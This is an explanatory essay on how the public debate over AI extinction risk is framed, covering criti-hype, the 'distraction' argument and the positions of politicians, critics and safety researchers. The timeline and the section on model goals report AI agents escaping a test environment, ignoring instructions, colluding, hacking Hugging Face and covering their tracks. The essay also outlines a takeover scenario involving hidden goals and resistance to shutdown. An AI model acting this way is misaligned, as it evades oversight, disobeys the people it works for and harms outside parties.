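# AI Risk as an Elite Concern or a Labour and Corporate-Power Concern: How the Public Debate Is Framed

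## The dispute and the people in it

The public debate about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) is partly a debate about the people who warn of them. Since 2023 the heads of leading AI companies, several of the field's most honoured scientists and a growing number of politicians have said that AI could one day kill all or nearly all people. This possibility is called extinction risk; the broader term "existential risk" also includes a permanent loss of human control. Some people call these warnings advertising, a distraction from the harm AI already does, or a campaign funded by a few rich donors. Others accept the danger and blame the people who own the companies. Arguments about what AI will do have become mixed with arguments about class, money and motive, especially in the United States.

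Much of the quarrel goes back to a one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published on 30 May 2023. It said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, and the chief executives of three leading AI companies, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Meta's leaders did not sign. The same day, the Los Angeles Times article *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023) reported suspicion of the signers' motives. In it, the technology writer Alex Kantrowitz guessed that the campaign might be linked to AI executives' calls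 for regulation. The article also recalled the view of the newspaper's columnist Brian Merchant that talk of doom was good marketing for Altman.

### Framing

Communication scholars analyse such arguments by looking at how they frame an issue. In *Framing*, Entman (1993) writes that to frame is to "select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them more salient", meaning more noticeable, meaningful or memorable to an audience. A speaker who does this typically defines a problem, names its cause, passes moral judgement on whoever is responsible and recommends a remedy. Entman's example was American news coverage of the cold war. Reporters picked out foreign civil wars as the problem and communist rebels as the source, condemned the rebels as atheistic aggressors, and endorsed US support for the other side. A text may contain only some of the four parts, and which ones it leaves out is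 often interesting.

Entman used an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky to show that this kind of selection can change minds. They asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600, one with a certain result and the other a gamble. When the researchers described the certain result as 200 people saved, 72 percent chose it, but 22 percent did when they described the same result as 400 people dead. Entman also cautioned that finding a frame in a text does not establish that it influenced readers, who bring their own ideas and may not adopt those in the text.

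Blame is a large part of how people frame AI. In *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) combined computer analysis of millions of newspaper articles and social media posts with 57 interviews of AI professionals, held in 2021 and 2023. They identified four difficulties that people use frames to cope with, including deciding who is responsible for AI's effects on society. They also found a continuing dispute over whether to slow AI development or speed it up. Their data stop in 2024, before most of the events below. Because their interviewees worked in the field, the study is a better guide to what insiders argue about than to what the public thinks.

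### The case for extinction risk

The starkest version of the case is a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their starting point, as summarised in The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, is that OpenAI and its rivals are trying to build AI that is smarter than humans at everything. This is usually called superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. Human aims are complicated and hard to specify in code, and people who fear extinction hold that nobody has a method for making sure that a powerful system's goals are compatible with ours (the "alignment problem"). In a scenario described in an essay from the Social Science Research Council, a system that had other goals and was much cleverer than people could get its way by deception, persuasion or force, and accumulate enough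 power to destroy us. It would not need to be malicious, because, in a line of Yudkowsky's that Arc quotes, "you are made of atoms which it can use for something else". Soares rates the chance of catastrophe at more than 95 percent and Yudkowsky at 99.5 percent, and both want every country to ban frontier AI research indefinitely. Others who accept this reasoning give far lower odds.

### Who says what

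Most of the people in the dispute disagree about whether extinction or a permanent loss of control is a serious possibility, and about who is to blame.

David Sacks answers no to the first question. Sacks is a venture capitalist who served as President Trump's AI and crypto "czar" until March 2026 and now chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. *Trump's AI czar plants flag in 'doomer' debate* (Lichtenberg, 2025) reported in August 2025 his view that humans were still in control of what they had made. In September 2026 he told CBS News, "I think this is becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, 2026). Sacks frames the problem as public fear caused by money. He blamed American distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex", by which he meant a network of organisations that depend on donations from effective altruists (Roytburg,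 2025, *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*). "Doomer" is a mostly hostile label for people who think AI is likely to cause catastrophe, and effective altruists are members of a movement that seeks to do the most good it can with its resources and funds a good deal of AI safety work. As a remedy, Sacks would leave the companies to product liability law and the market.

Some writers on the left agree with Sacks that the danger is exaggerated but disagree with him about nearly everything else. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, in their 2025 book *The AI Con*, treat talk of existential risk as a scam and today's AI as elaborate autocomplete. Phillips (2026), in *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk*, reports that the British socialist author Richard Seymour called AI risk "100 percent bullshit" and a public relations game. These critics see the problem as the harm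 AI companies are doing now through surveillance, the taking of data, bad working conditions for data workers in poorer countries, and data centres' use of electricity and water, and they blame the companies for it. Sacks and Seymour therefore both think that somebody manufactured the alarm, but they blame different parties, and each sees the party the other blames as a victim or a bystander. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, is more careful than Seymour, arguing that the warnings are convenient for tech executives whether or not they privately believe them.

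Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, thinks the danger is real. With Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, he has proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence, a pause in advanced AI research until the United States has a strict safety regime, and international treaties. He criticizes the billionaires who own and direct the companies. Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist, criticizes the same people from the right. In a New York Times interview excerpted by the blog emptywheel (2025), he complained of an "ascendant technocratic oligarchy" around the White House. He was talking about Sacks's conflicts of interest, so the remark is evidence of whom he blames but weak evidence of what he expects AI to do.

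AI safety researchers, who work inside and outside the companies, study how advanced AI could cause catastrophe and how to prevent it. They also think the danger is real, but they put more weight on causes that would remain if the owners were better people. One cause is technical. Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". He put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent. The other cause is competition between companies and between countries, which pushes each to go faster than it might like. In Entman's terms, this framing has a detailed diagnosis and a comparatively weak moral judgement, which may be one reason people looking for someone to blame find it unsatisfying.

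| | Blames the safety movement and its donors | Blames the companies and their owners | Stresses technical difficulty and competition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Danger exaggerated | David Sacks | Emily Bender, Alex Hanna, Richard Seymour | |
| Danger real | | Bernie Sanders, Greg Casar, Steve Bannon | Evan Hubinger, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares |

The table is a simplification, most of all in its lower right cell. In *Views on AI aren't binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) examined the older quarrel between "AI ethics", which concentrates on bias, inequality and other present harms, and "AI alignment", which concentrates on losing control of powerful systems. One stereotype they try to debunk is that safety researchers see only a technical problem. They found that both sides worry about competitive pressure and weak accountability, and support many of the same policies.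 According to the paper, the two sides differ mainly in how likely they think uncontrollable AI is, but also in values and professional culture. Safety researchers also blame companies. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, accused the companies of "gambling with our lives".

Several prominent people do not fit in the table, most obviously the chief executives. In September 2026, Altman, Amodei and Elon Musk all urged a slowdown, arguing that the technology might become too powerful too soon, and all three run companies that are building it. Musk had already signed an open letter in March 2023 that asked for a six-month pause, and the press soon reported that he was backing a competitor to ChatGPT.

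The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus is hard to classify for another reason. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, accepts that AI does harm and carries many serious risks, but rejects the extinction scenario as fantasy. He blames the companies for hubris and the "Doomers" for warnings that he thinks have brought the companies more investment and power. Unlike Seymour, he believes that at least some people at the companies mean what they say. Leigh Phillips, writing for the socialist magazine Jacobin, falls between the two rows. He grants that there is hype, but cites warnings of serious dangers from AI by independent academics, the governor of the Bank of England and Britain's AI Security Institute. He argues that a reader can doubt extinction and still conclude that the sceptics have underestimated the technology.

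Even Sacks has shifted slightly. He still thinks the fear is overblown, but he now blames the companies too. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he answered the two companies' chief executives by saying that if superintelligence worried them, they could agree not to build it, and that they should stop asking the government to suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel".

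### Lovely's four camps

The journalist Garrison Lovely divides the field differently in his 2026 book *Obsolete*, about what its subtitle calls the AI industry's "trillion-dollar race to replace us". Jacobin's review of the book, *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026), is a convenient summary. The byline names Lovely, but Christopher Webb, a London critic, wrote the review. It appears on Webb's author page at Jacobin and refers to Lovely in the third person.

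Lovely begins by sorting people into three camps by their view of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI's charter defines as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. "Worriers" think AGI is possible and probably catastrophic. "Accelerationists", such as the investor Marc Andreessen, also believe in its power but want companies to build it as fast as they can. "Critics", including Bender, doubt that AGI is possible and consider the talk about it hype. Critics share the worriers' wish to restrain the industry, but agree with accelerationists that hypothetical catastrophes should not decide present policy. The alliances are stranger among politicians and lobbyists, where Musk has sided with the Service Employees International Union against Andreessen and the Democrat Nancy Pelosi.

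Lovely adds a fourth camp, the "reformers", and places himself in it. Reformers hold that competitive pressure, concentrated power and a lack of accountability would be behind both a chatbot that encourages a teenager's suicide and a superintelligence that escapes human control. In a book excerpt he posted on an effective altruism forum as Garrison, Lovely takes AI's potential seriously, unlike the critics. He also differs from "classic AI safety" by denying that there can be purely technical solutions, and he looks to governance instead.

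Lovely's scheme and the table agree on Bender and Yudkowsky. They differ on Sanders and on Sacks, who shares the accelerationists' dislike of regulation but not their view of AI as almost limitless. Lovely defines his first three camps by what people expect of AI, so Sanders would count as a worrier alongside Hubinger, even though Sanders campaigns against billionaires and Hubinger works for an AI company. Sanders is closer to the reformers on the cause, but still differs on the remedy. Lovely understands the wish to "press stop on AI" but wants to redirect the technology towards scientific discovery, while the Sanders and Casar bill would permanently ban superintelligence. Reformers also fit both of the table's last two columns, because they treat competition and concentrated ownership as parts of one problem.

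### Timeline, May 2023 to September 2026

- 30 May 2023: The Center for AI Safety published the extinction statement.
- November 2023: OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, who returned within days. Online supporters of "effective accelerationism", the movement for building AI as fast as possible, blamed "doomers" and effective altruists, as Fortune (2023) reported.
- September 2024: California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a state bill on the safety of the largest AI models. Lovely, in Jacobin, blamed a pressure campaign by the technology industry.
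- September 2025: Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.
- November 2025: Sacks accused the "Doomer Industrial Complex" of turning Americans against AI.
- July 2026: More than 1,200 employees of OpenAI and Anthropic signed a statement that urged the White House to slow their companies down, according to Pirate Wires (2026), an outlet hostile to effective altruism.
- Early September 2026: Sanders and Casar announced their bill, shortly after news that OpenAI's AI agents had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Days later Coxon resigned, and Hubinger publicly backed his account of what people at the companies believe.
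- Mid-September 2026: Altman, Amodei and Musk called for a slowdown. Sacks told the companies to go ahead without favours from the government, and Lennard called the executives' warnings a distraction.

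## The argument that extinction warnings are a sales pitch

People who accuse the AI companies of advertising by frightening the public often use the word "criti-hype". Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined it in his 2021 essay *You're Doing It Wrong* for criticism that "both feeds and feeds on hype". Belshaw's *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug* quotes Vinsel's complaint about critics who accept a start-up's claims about how drastically its product will change society, but present the change as a disaster instead of a blessing. These critics believe they are opposing the company, but anyone they convince also comes to believe that the product is as powerful as the company says.

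Facebook's critics did something like this after 2016, when many people blamed Brexit and the election of Donald Trump on Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy that had harvested Facebook users' data. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers’ Playbook* recalls the journalist Joseph Bernstein's objection that such alarm "supports Facebook's sales pitch". Advertisers would be eager to believe that Facebook adverts can swing an election.

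Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All*, a podcast interview with Vinsel, connected the word "criti-hype" with AI that fires nuclear weapons or turns people into paperclips. By the autumn of 2026, people were using the word mainly about insiders. Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, an article for the British campaign group Pull the Plug, defines it as "the use of hyperbolic self-criticism to promote the power of tech". Jones accuses insiders of exaggerating to promote their own company's product, whereas Vinsel was criticising outsiders who had accepted a company's claims uncritically. Outsiders can profit too, and Vinsel complained that academics had received significant grants to study the social and moral side of one emerging technology after another. But showing that outsiders overrate a technology does not show that insiders are promoting it.

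Luccioni and LaCroix (2026) argue in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* that protesters who treat "AI" as a single autonomous agent unintentionally support the companies' own story, which is Vinsel's point. They also think the industry's leaders cultivate the alarm on purpose, and they call this an inverted moral panic. In most moral panics, politicians and newspapers stir up fear of a marginal group, but here the people spreading the fear are selling the thing they warn about.

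### The argument and its three versions

Set out in steps, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. A product that could end humanity must be extraordinarily powerful.
2. When investors, customers and governments believe that a company's product is that powerful, the company gets more money and influence.
3. The companies know this.
4. So the public should treat their warnings as promotion.

People who accept the fourth step can mean at least three things by it: that the warnings are lies, that the speakers believe them and the companies profit anyway, or only that the warnings work as advertising, whatever anyone intends. A private record of what executives believed could refute the first claim but not the third, which concerns the warnings' effect on investors and customers.

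Emily Bender and Alex Hanna come closest to saying that the warnings are lies when they talk of a scam in *The AI Con*. Phillips summarises their view as being that a language model is a "stochastic parrot" that pieces together likely sequences of words without understanding them. But a scam requires someone who knows the claims are false, and their argument is about the technology. Even if they are right about it, the people who fear it could be sincerely mistaken.

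Richard Seymour has made this argument in two ways. In a post on X, he dismissed AI risk as a PR game, treating the warnings as a deliberate ploy. In a longer essay, Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), published on 16 September, he does not doubt that Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger, the Anthropic insiders whose warnings had set off the argument, believe what they say. He argues that a sincere belief can still serve a company, because if somebody is going to build dangerous AI anyway, conscientious people had better build it first, and the danger becomes a reason to fund them. He notes that such fears were part of the justification for founding OpenAI in 2015 as a competitor to DeepMind, which Google had recently acquired.

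Brian Merchant has moved in a similar direction. In a 2023 Los Angeles Times column, quoted by Techdirt, he wrote that ubiquitous doomsaying was just what OpenAI wanted, because a company that sells "fearsome power" need not worry about scaring off customers. That column attributes an intention to OpenAI. Merchant (2026), in *The AI extinction narrative is winning out*, focuses more on whom the story serves, which he says is Anthropic and OpenAI. He also recounts how the computer scientist John McCarthy sought money for a summer study in 1956. By Merchant's account, a duller proposal had failed, and McCarthy later said that he invented the term "artificial intelligence" because "we had to do something". The anecdote is decent evidence that AI researchers choose words with funders in mind. It is weaker evidence about extinction warnings, since McCarthy was making a promise rather than warning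 of a danger.

Michael Serazio, a professor of communication at Boston College, makes the version of this argument that says least about anyone's motives. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, writes that the warnings are part of the sales pitch, "intentional or not", and that they can be both alarmist and advertising. He jokes that if AI can destroy civilisation, it can surely deal with some of your emails. He also points out that the March 2023 open letter calling for a pause came before hundreds of billions of dollars of investment. The alarm evidently did not frighten investors away, but this is far from showing that it attracted them.

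### Whether fear brings in money

Serazio's joke assumes that a warning about a future superintelligence, which is what Coxon and Hubinger fear, also advertises the model on sale today. In the usual scenario, the future system is lethal because it does something other than what its owners want, which in office software is a defect. A buyer who took the warning literally would have a reason to doubt the product. Investors, however, are paying for future profits, and a company that might soon build the most powerful technology in history is attractive to them if they can ignore the risk of extinction.

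The best evidence about investors comes from Peck (2026), *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries*, who interviewed analysts and fund managers about the Anthropic warnings in the week they appeared, shortly before the company's expected stock market flotation. Mandeep Singh of Bloomberg Intelligence thought the warnings were, if anything, good for AI companies, because if the models are that dangerous, companies and governments will have to buy AI to defend themselves against AI. He said of the publicity, "That's what you want when you are doing an IPO roadshow". Naveen Sarma, an analyst at S&P, said that investors did not care about an AI apocalypse and that the question did not come up in meetings.

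Singh supports the second premise, and Sarma's answer suggests that the warnings make little difference. But Singh also said that investors were focusing on revenue, given how fast the companies had grown. His defence-spending mechanism also works without any mention of extinction, since a wave of AI-assisted hacking would have the same effect. These are a few people's impressions, gathered within days of the event, and nobody in the article had measured anything.

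The New Republic's *The AI Giants’ Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* uses timing as evidence. In January 2026 Dario Amodei published "The Adolescence of Technology", an essay on the dangers of AI, and seventeen days later Anthropic raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion. The magazine says that this was no coincidence and calls the essay "a pitch deck too". But investors usually negotiate a deal of that size for some time before the company announces it, so the essay may well have come too late to affect it. Anthropic also often publishes warnings and often raises money, so some warning will fall shortly before some funding round even if the two are unrelated. A better test would compare companies that warn a lot with similar companies that don't, or look at what investors did after an unexpected warning.

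Some academic work examines the promotional effect, though it deals with rhetoric. *Ask Me Anything* (2026), a study in the *International Journal of Communication*, examined how various actors built up the hype around ChatGPT. It identifies several building blocks of that hype, including panic about the "weird and eerie" side of chatbots, the habit of describing language models as if they contained knowledge, and the spectacle of a battle between tech giants. This supports the idea that fear can be part of hype. However, unease about a strange chatbot is much milder than fear of extinction, and the study does not estimate the commercial value of either.

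The companies' own adverts fit the theory badly. Serazio looked at more than seventy AI commercials and found themes such as efficiency and entrepreneurial empowerment. In the adverts, AI organises book clubs, writes a child's fan letter and helps with a eulogy, which suggests that the companies want it to look friendly. A defender of the sales-pitch argument could say that the extinction warnings are aimed at investors and governments rather than at the consumers who watch television adverts. That may be true, but it narrows the second premise considerably.

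Warnings can also hurt the company that issues them. Paul Kedrosky, an investor whom Peck interviewed, said that some of his peers feared the talk of doom would lead the White House to take a stake in Anthropic and dilute everyone else's. The government had already acted against the company. On 27 February 2026, as Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents* recounts, Trump and his defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, designated Anthropic a threat to the national security supply chain. They barred it and any business that used its products from government contracts. Anthropic had refused to let the government use its AI for domestic surveillance or for autonomous weapons beyond human control, and OpenAI quickly took the work.

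Anthropic suffered that harm for a refusal, not for a warning about extinction, but Marcus suggests in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* that the two are connected. People had told the government for years that this technology was "the hinge of history", and he thinks this may be part of why Hegseth was so aggressive. If Marcus is right, officials did believe in the product's power, as the second premise predicts, and the company suffered for it. Executives seem to have noticed other drawbacks too. Gizmodo's *The AI Doomers Who Are Playing With Fire* describes the early warnings as both a sales tactic and an earnest prediction, and reports that AI executives told everyone to calm down once some of the public anger had turned violent.

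### What the companies know

By September 2026, any executive who read the financial press knew that an extinction scare might help a flotation. That doesn't show that this is why executives warn about extinction, and the history counts against it. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, links to a 62-page discussion from October 2013 in which Amodei debated strategy on the dangers of superintelligence with Eliezer Yudkowsky and others. At the time, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed, and Amodei did not work in the technology industry. The AI researcher David Krueger told a Canadian parliamentary committee, in testimony on openparliament.ca, that the idea of a corporate PR stunt was "demonstrably false" because the concerns go back decades. Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, describes the extinction story as one that the industry itself has imposed, but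 he is mistaken about its origin, because the industry took it over from people who had been telling it for years.

Alexander also repeats an anecdote from the New Yorker. In 2017 Page Hedley, whom Amodei had hired to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics, proposed that the company form a coalition with its rivals, which might avert a catastrophic arms race. As Hedley remembered it, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept replying, "So how do we raise more money?" Apparently the executive who cared most about fundraising did not then see the danger of AI as a way to raise money. This is one man's memory of a few meetings, and OpenAI could have changed its view later.

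Other industries with dangerous products have mostly behaved differently. Newport accuses AI companies of "doom trolling" in *Dear AI Companies*, and one of his readers commented that fossil fuel firms concealed the harm they did, presumably for the same reason that AI firms advertise theirs. If concealing a danger and announcing it both count as evidence of greed, then greed explains neither. Newport himself takes the staff at their word in a later response to Hubinger, *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, and is appalled that they carry on.

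All this is strong evidence against the claim that the warnings are lies, but they could still be exaggerated. Krueger himself allowed that chief executives may sometimes overstate the risk to hype a product, and someone who has believed in the risk since 2013 can still notice in 2026 that warning about it has become profitable.

### Phillips's reply

Leigh Phillips answered Seymour's post on X in the same magazine, a day after Seymour's essay appeared. Phillips concedes a good deal. Some of the same Silicon Valley circles had sold the public on crypto and the metaverse, and earlier prophecies of doom, from overpopulation to black holes at the Large Hadron Collider, had come to nothing. But the moral of "The Boy Who Cried Wolf", he says, was never that there are no wolves. Criti-hype may be a plausible explanation of the warnings, deliberate or unwitting, and it still "should not substitute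 for examining evidence". (Jones tells the same fable against the "Tech Bros", whose exaggerations he thinks will make people ignore real risks, such as AI that helps to build bioweapons.)

This reply works against all three versions, because none of them bears on whether the warnings are true. A drug company profits when people believe a disease is dangerous, but the disease may still be dangerous. A motive can give people reason to trust a speaker's unsupported word less, so it makes sense to ask whether people with nothing to sell agree.

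Many researchers outside the AI companies also take catastrophic risk seriously. Alexander, a blogger sympathetic to the AI safety movement, cites a 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences, most of them academics without a company affiliation. More than half gave at least a 10 percent chance to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and 72 percent wanted more priority for safety research. These results make it hard to maintain, as Luccioni and LaCroix do, that the main proponents of the catastrophic-risk view are the chief executives, chief scientists and big investors of the leading AI companies. A financial stake in AI can also give people a reason to dismiss the risk. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, runs a $3 billion AI company and says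 he isn't worried.

Alexander goes further and says that unaffiliated experts are "just as concerned" as those in the companies. The survey figures he gives don't compare the two groups, so they don't support this claim. The survey question also combines extinction with disempowerment, and a respondent could fear disempowerment without much fearing extinction. He counts Hinton as independent, although Hinton worked at Google until 2023.

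Phillips's examples support a narrower conclusion than Hubinger's. The governor of the Bank of England warned of systemic risk to banks, and Britain's AI Security Institute has turned to cyberwarfare and catastrophic structural risks, which are serious but need not end in extinction. In *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, published in the Nation, Futrelle (2026) wrote that recent reports of the technology's destructive power were reason to "be afraid, and regulate aggressively".

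Other writers on the left object to the idea of hype for reasons unrelated to extinction. Blix argues in *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us* that AI is a series of political projects, and that removing all the hype would leave those projects in place and solve hardly any problems. On this view, Seymour would gain very little by winning his argument about advertising.

### Whether language models have goals

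In his Jacobin essay, Seymour answers the demand for evidence by arguing that the extinction scenario rests on a confusion about what a language model is. He needs this argument as well as the claim about motives, because if models can have goals, the fear might be correct however much money it makes. If models cannot have goals, the fear is a fantasy, and it is reasonable to look for another explanation of why people spread it.

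He gives a fair account of the theory he rejects, which he traces to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In this theory, a system can be highly capable whatever its goals are. During training it may pick up a goal that nobody intended, such as not getting switched off, and it would then have a reason to hide the goal until it could act on it. Almost any such goal would also give it reasons to preserve itself, stop people from changing the goal, become more capable and gather resources.

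Seymour replies that a language model has no more internal goals than a thermostat or a motion detector. It is "a fixed function that iterates whenever it is used", with no subjectivity and no active existence over time. Researchers may talk as if it had goals because this helps predict its behaviour (philosophers call this the intentional stance). They may also call the loss function, the measure of error that training reduces, a goal. But these terms describe regular behaviour, and he insists that a regularity in the output does not cause anything. In his view, the extinction scenario treats the described goal as a real cause inside the machine, able to generate new goals, and criti-hype exploits this mistake.

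The thermostat is an awkward example for him, because its setting is a physical state inside the device that causes the heating to come on. Changing the setting changes the temperature of the room, whether or not the thermostat has any feelings about it. The theory of misaligned AI needs goals only in this sense, though in a far more complicated system. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) argue that AI trained like the most capable models of the time could learn "internally-represented goals". This means, roughly, that the network represents some outcome and uses the representation to choose what to do. Such goals could carry over to situations unlike those in training. They are also distinct from the loss function, which scores the model from outside while it learns. Much of the worry is that a model could score well in training while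 learning a goal that its designers never wanted.

Being a "fixed function" does little to stop a model from pursuing a plan either. Its internal numbers stay the same while people use it, but a company that runs it as an agent repeatedly feeds its output and the results of its actions back in. This loop can keep a plan going across many passes through the function, even though each pass lasts only a moment.

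Ngo and colleagues say only that models could learn such goals. The agents that broke out of OpenAI's test environment are some evidence about how models behave in practice. By Phillips's account, they went on the web despite explicit instructions not to, collaborated with one another and tried to cover their tracks while hacking Hugging Face. Anthropic and Meta then admitted that their own models had escaped in similar ways. The agents hacked Hugging Face even if, as Seymour could say, this too was a regularity in the output with no real goal behind it. He already accepts that talk of goals "predicts well in a range of tested circumstances", so he and the safety researchers really disagree about whether it would still predict well in untested circumstances, with much more capable systems.

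The escape does not establish the rest of the scenario. Agents that break out of a test are a long way from a system that conceals its aims, copies itself elsewhere and takes over a bioweapons laboratory, and Seymour can reasonably ask by what "obscure process" it would come to want everyone dead. That is a reason to think the chain of events improbable, and one could debate its probability with Hubinger, who himself thinks extinction within the decade is more likely not to happen. Seymour's claim that language models cannot have goals at all was supposed to make that debate unnecessary, but it fails to do so.

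## The argument that extinction warnings distract from present harms

People who accept that the executives are sincere and that a language model can have goals may still object to how much attention extinction gets. They say that time and money are limited, and that whatever is spent on a catastrophe that may never happen can't help the people AI already harms. Lennard's complaint about the chief executives was a version of this argument, but others had made it earlier. In May 2023, on the day the Center for AI Safety published its statement, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) argued in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* that the greatest risks come from the people who control a technology. Nature's editors soon urged everyone to stop "talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", in an editorial that *Big bang, low bar* quotes.

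### O'Sullivan and AlgorithmWatch

James O'Sullivan makes a sweeping version of the argument in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, an essay for the magazine Noema. He thinks talk of superintelligence turns questions about corporate accountability and lost jobs into "abstract philosophical puzzles about consciousness and control", and that this is no accident. While people debate whether a future machine will kill everyone, he writes, they are not discussing the Amazon warehouse worker whose movements an algorithm dictates, or the content moderators, mostly in poorer countries, who look at child abuse so that AI systems can learn to filter it. He says attention, money and regulation have all moved towards the hypothetical danger. He suggests that people may see little reason to reorganise the workplace if work itself might soon be obsolete.

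The essay has few numbers, and its legal examples give its argument mixed support. O'Sullivan points out that President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI put its strongest obligations on the developers of very large models. But by his own account the order also mentioned civil rights, labour and discrimination, and the European Union's AI Act tries to regulate present harms.

AlgorithmWatch, a European group that studies the social effects of automated systems, objects more narrowly to longtermism, the idea that the far-future effects of our actions should dominate our decisions. In the group's position paper, *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Müller and Spielkamp say that they take long-term risks seriously and that work on near and distant dangers could in theory help each other. They argue that longtermism prevents this because "one framework is designed to override the other":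 longtermists multiply even a 1 percent chance of extinction by a practically infinite number of future people, and no present harm can compete with the result.

This argument works against some longtermists, but many people who fear extinction have a case that doesn't depend on future generations. If Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10 percent chance of extinction within a decade is right, the expected number of deaths among people now alive is more than 800 million. Müller and Spielkamp make a better objection to the figure itself. Nobody can check such a probability against past cases, as one can with coin flips, and they call its apparent exactness false precision. But then the disagreement is about how likely extinction is, and anyone who calls the warnings a distraction has already assumed that it is not very likely.

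### The argument premise by premise

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, rebuilt the argument from articles, blog posts and interviews. By existential risk they mean mainly extinction. In their version it goes roughly like this:

1. Talk of existential risk has four effects. It increases hype and investment in AI, it lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation, it leads AI companies to frame public discussion around future risks, and it leads politicians to concentrate their proposals on future AI.
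2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the real harms that AI causes today.
3. So it distracts from those harms.

They find the argument largely unsupported. One of the seven authors, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter asking for a pause, so they have a stake in the debate. On investment, they think ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation, because it both attracted money and made people worry. More investment could also pay for work on both present and future problems. On executives, they reply that business leaders have dominated policy debates in many industries, and that in tobacco and energy they usually played the dangers down. The executives' prominence probably comes from the power and money they already had.

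Swoboda and colleagues see little evidence for the third effect, that companies steer discussion towards the future. They mention that in February 2024 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called the biased output of the company's image generator "unacceptable" and took the feature offline. One incident is weak evidence of how companies usually talk. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026) provides some evidence for the effect from a larger sample. It covers 424 web articles and 180 publications from OpenAI, in which safety and risk are dominant themes and ethics is marginal. However, "safety" in those texts includes reliability, security and transparency, so this does not show that OpenAI talks mainly about extinction or even mainly about the future.

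Their reply about politicians is stronger. In California, Governor Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems but vetoed SB 1047, the bill aimed at catastrophic risk.

They also reject the second premise, because attention isn't always zero-sum, and someone who starts worrying about a very large danger may begin to notice smaller ones. But they concede that there may be some trade-offs. For instance, removing bias and abuse from a model's training data might do nothing to prevent extinction. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) explains that research priorities can diverge because some harms come from highly competent AI with the wrong aim, while others come from AI that does its job badly. A researcher worried about misinformation may try to stop models from making things up, which would do little about the first kind of harm. The priorities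 can also overlap. According to *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022), the social and political damage that AI does now could make other existential risks worse, in which case reducing that damage would also reduce those risks.

The four effects in the reconstruction do not cover O'Sullivan's suggestion that the thought of extinction makes ordinary reforms look petty. This may be the most interesting part of his case. Two political scientists have tested a psychological claim close to it.

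### Public concern

The claim that extinction warnings distract from present harms could mean that the public worries less about those harms, the press covers them less, funders pay for less research on them, or lawmakers give them less time. Any of these could happen without the others. For example, a foundation can change its grants without voters noticing. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, combines several of these meanings. He lists misallocated resources, regulatory capture (rules that come to serve the firms they should restrain) and "public paralysis", in which people accept present harms as the price of averting an apocalypse. He calls all three observable but does not measure any of them.

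The best evidence about public concern comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), which reports three online experiments run between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. One group read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. Another group read five about immediate harms such as bias or misinformation, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that differences in tone would not affect the results.

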